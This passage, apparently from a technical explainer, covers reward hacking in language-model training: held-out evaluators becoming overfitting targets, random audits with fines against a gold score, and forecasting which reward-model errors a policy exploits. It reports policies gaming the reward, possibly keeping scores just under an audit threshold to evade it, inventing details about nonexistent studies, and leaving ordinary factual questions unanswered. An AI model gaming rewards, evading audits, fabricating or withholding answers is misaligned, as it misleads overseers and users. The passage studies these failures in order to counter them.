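One objection to this rule is that repeated use makes the held-out evaluator another target for overfitting. If the original policy and its six successors were all equally good, the highest of their seven scores would overstate the winner's quality by about 1.35 standard errors, or 3.2 points in the example. If the developer also used readers' scores to compare 100 training settings, the overstatement would grow to about 6 points. A fresh set of comparisons, used once at the end, would give a fair estimate of the chosen version's quality.

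Fresh comparisons can't remove a bias that the held-out evaluator shares with the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models in the loop, and with a prompted language model that did not use them. They found more reward hacking with the prompted model. If the readers in the bread example also like "truly fascinating", checking more often gives the developer more chances to select for that phrase.

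A check becomes a target faster when more information from it goes back into the loop. Wahi's held-out test returns only an overall pass rate, never the cases that failed. The same system has a reviewer model that explains its objections to proposed changes and allows up to three attempts. Wahi warns that a proposal accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit that reviewer better. Using a held-out score to choose when to stop creates fairly weak pressure to overfit, because the score only selects among a few versions. Sending the held-out judge's comments to the writer would put a second judge in the loop.

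### Auditing some of the texts

Wang, Du and colleagues deliberately used the trusted score in training, but only for some texts. In their method, a text normally earns its proxy score z_p. With probability p, an audit replaces that reward with

$$R=z_g-F\cdot\max(0,\ z_p-z_g-\tau)$$

where z_g is the gold score, F sets the size of the fine, and τ is how much rent the audit tolerates. Suppose a text has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.5, so its rent is 1.5, and τ is 1.0. An audit with F at 5 gives it a reward of −2.0, and one with F at 50 gives it −24.5. If every text were like this one, auditing 20% of them with F at 5 or 2% with F at 50 would lead to the same average fine of 0.5 points per text.

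The first is a penalty of 2.5 on one text in five, and the second is a penalty of 25 on one text in fifty.

| Training of the Qwen policy | Wins against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| 2% audited, F = 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% audited, gold score but no fine | 68.0% |
| 20% audited, F = 5 | 71.4% |
| Suspicious texts audited, F = 20 | 73.1% |

The gold score was now part of the training, so the researchers used two separate language models to judge the results. At the same average fine, auditing ten times as often raised the win rate by 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Rare, heavy fines cut the share of the proxy's gain that was rent from 41% to 20%, but they brought almost no improvement as measured by the judges. One reason may be that a few enormous fines dominate the updates.

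Frequent audits also put more of the gold score into training, which could explain part of their advantage. The researchers think the fines matter more, because auditing 5% of texts added only 1.4 points when there was no fine. They didn't test audits without fines at 20%, where the gold score would have had more influence.

The last row of the table comes from auditing texts that the Qwen-based reward model scored much higher than the Llama-based one did. A policy could learn to keep this gap just below the threshold, as some taxpayers keep their income just below the point where a higher rate starts. The researchers found 3.7% more texts than expected just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference between these two figures narrowly includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. The share of texts audited also rose from the planned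 5% to 8.2%, because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed.

### Forecasting what a policy will learn

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't show which of its errors a policy will exploit. The Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models in Wang, Du and colleagues' main experiment were both 79.8% accurate. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details in 97% to 100% of answers about nonexistent studies, laws and other things. Policies trained against the Llama-based model left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

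Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict such changes before training. Foresighted policy optimisation anticipates how a reward model will respond to the policy's text, whereas their method anticipates how the policy will respond to a new reward model. They sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, score them with the old and new reward models, and compute

$$\Delta s_k\approx\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k,\Delta r)\big]$$

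Here f_k is the amount of some feature in an answer, such as the number of list items, Δr is the change in the answer's score, and Δs_k is the predicted change in the feature's average. The constant κ depends on how long training lasts. Suppose four answers about bread have 0, 0, 4 and 8 list items, and the new reward model changes their scores by 0, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The covariance is −0.55, so the method predicts that the policy will use fewer list items. If the answers with lists are also longer, it predicts shorter answers too, even if the developer meant to discourage only lists.

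To test this, the researchers made eight reward models that scored headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources differently, plus one with no intended change. They trained six policies against each, for 54 runs of 200 steps, and fixed their predictions beforehand. Answers became extremely long under two of the reward models, so the researchers excluded those runs, following a rule they had set in advance. In the remaining runs, all 20 predictions that gave the same direction for every policy got the direction right, and the method explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, lists and length. With three ordinary replacements for the reward model, it explained 66%.

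Predicting the effect on rent was harder and also required a gold score for each sampled answer. The predicted ranking of the six altered reward models had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking between steps 20 and 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the actual rankings at the two stages were also nearly opposite. The policies had moved furthest when the new reward model valued headings less, and the early samples no longer represented what the policies wrote.

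The three ordinary replacements kept their order throughout, so the reversal may be uncommon in practice, but three is a small number. The researchers recommend recomputing the forecast from a later version of the policy during training. They also applied the method to 13 remedies from the earlier study, including audits and length penalties, but they already knew the results. At three points in training, the predictions correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with the actual changes in rent, but only at 0.28 to 0.51 with the changes in the gold score. The method therefore predicted which remedy would shrink the gap between the two scores much better than it predicted which would most improve the answers.
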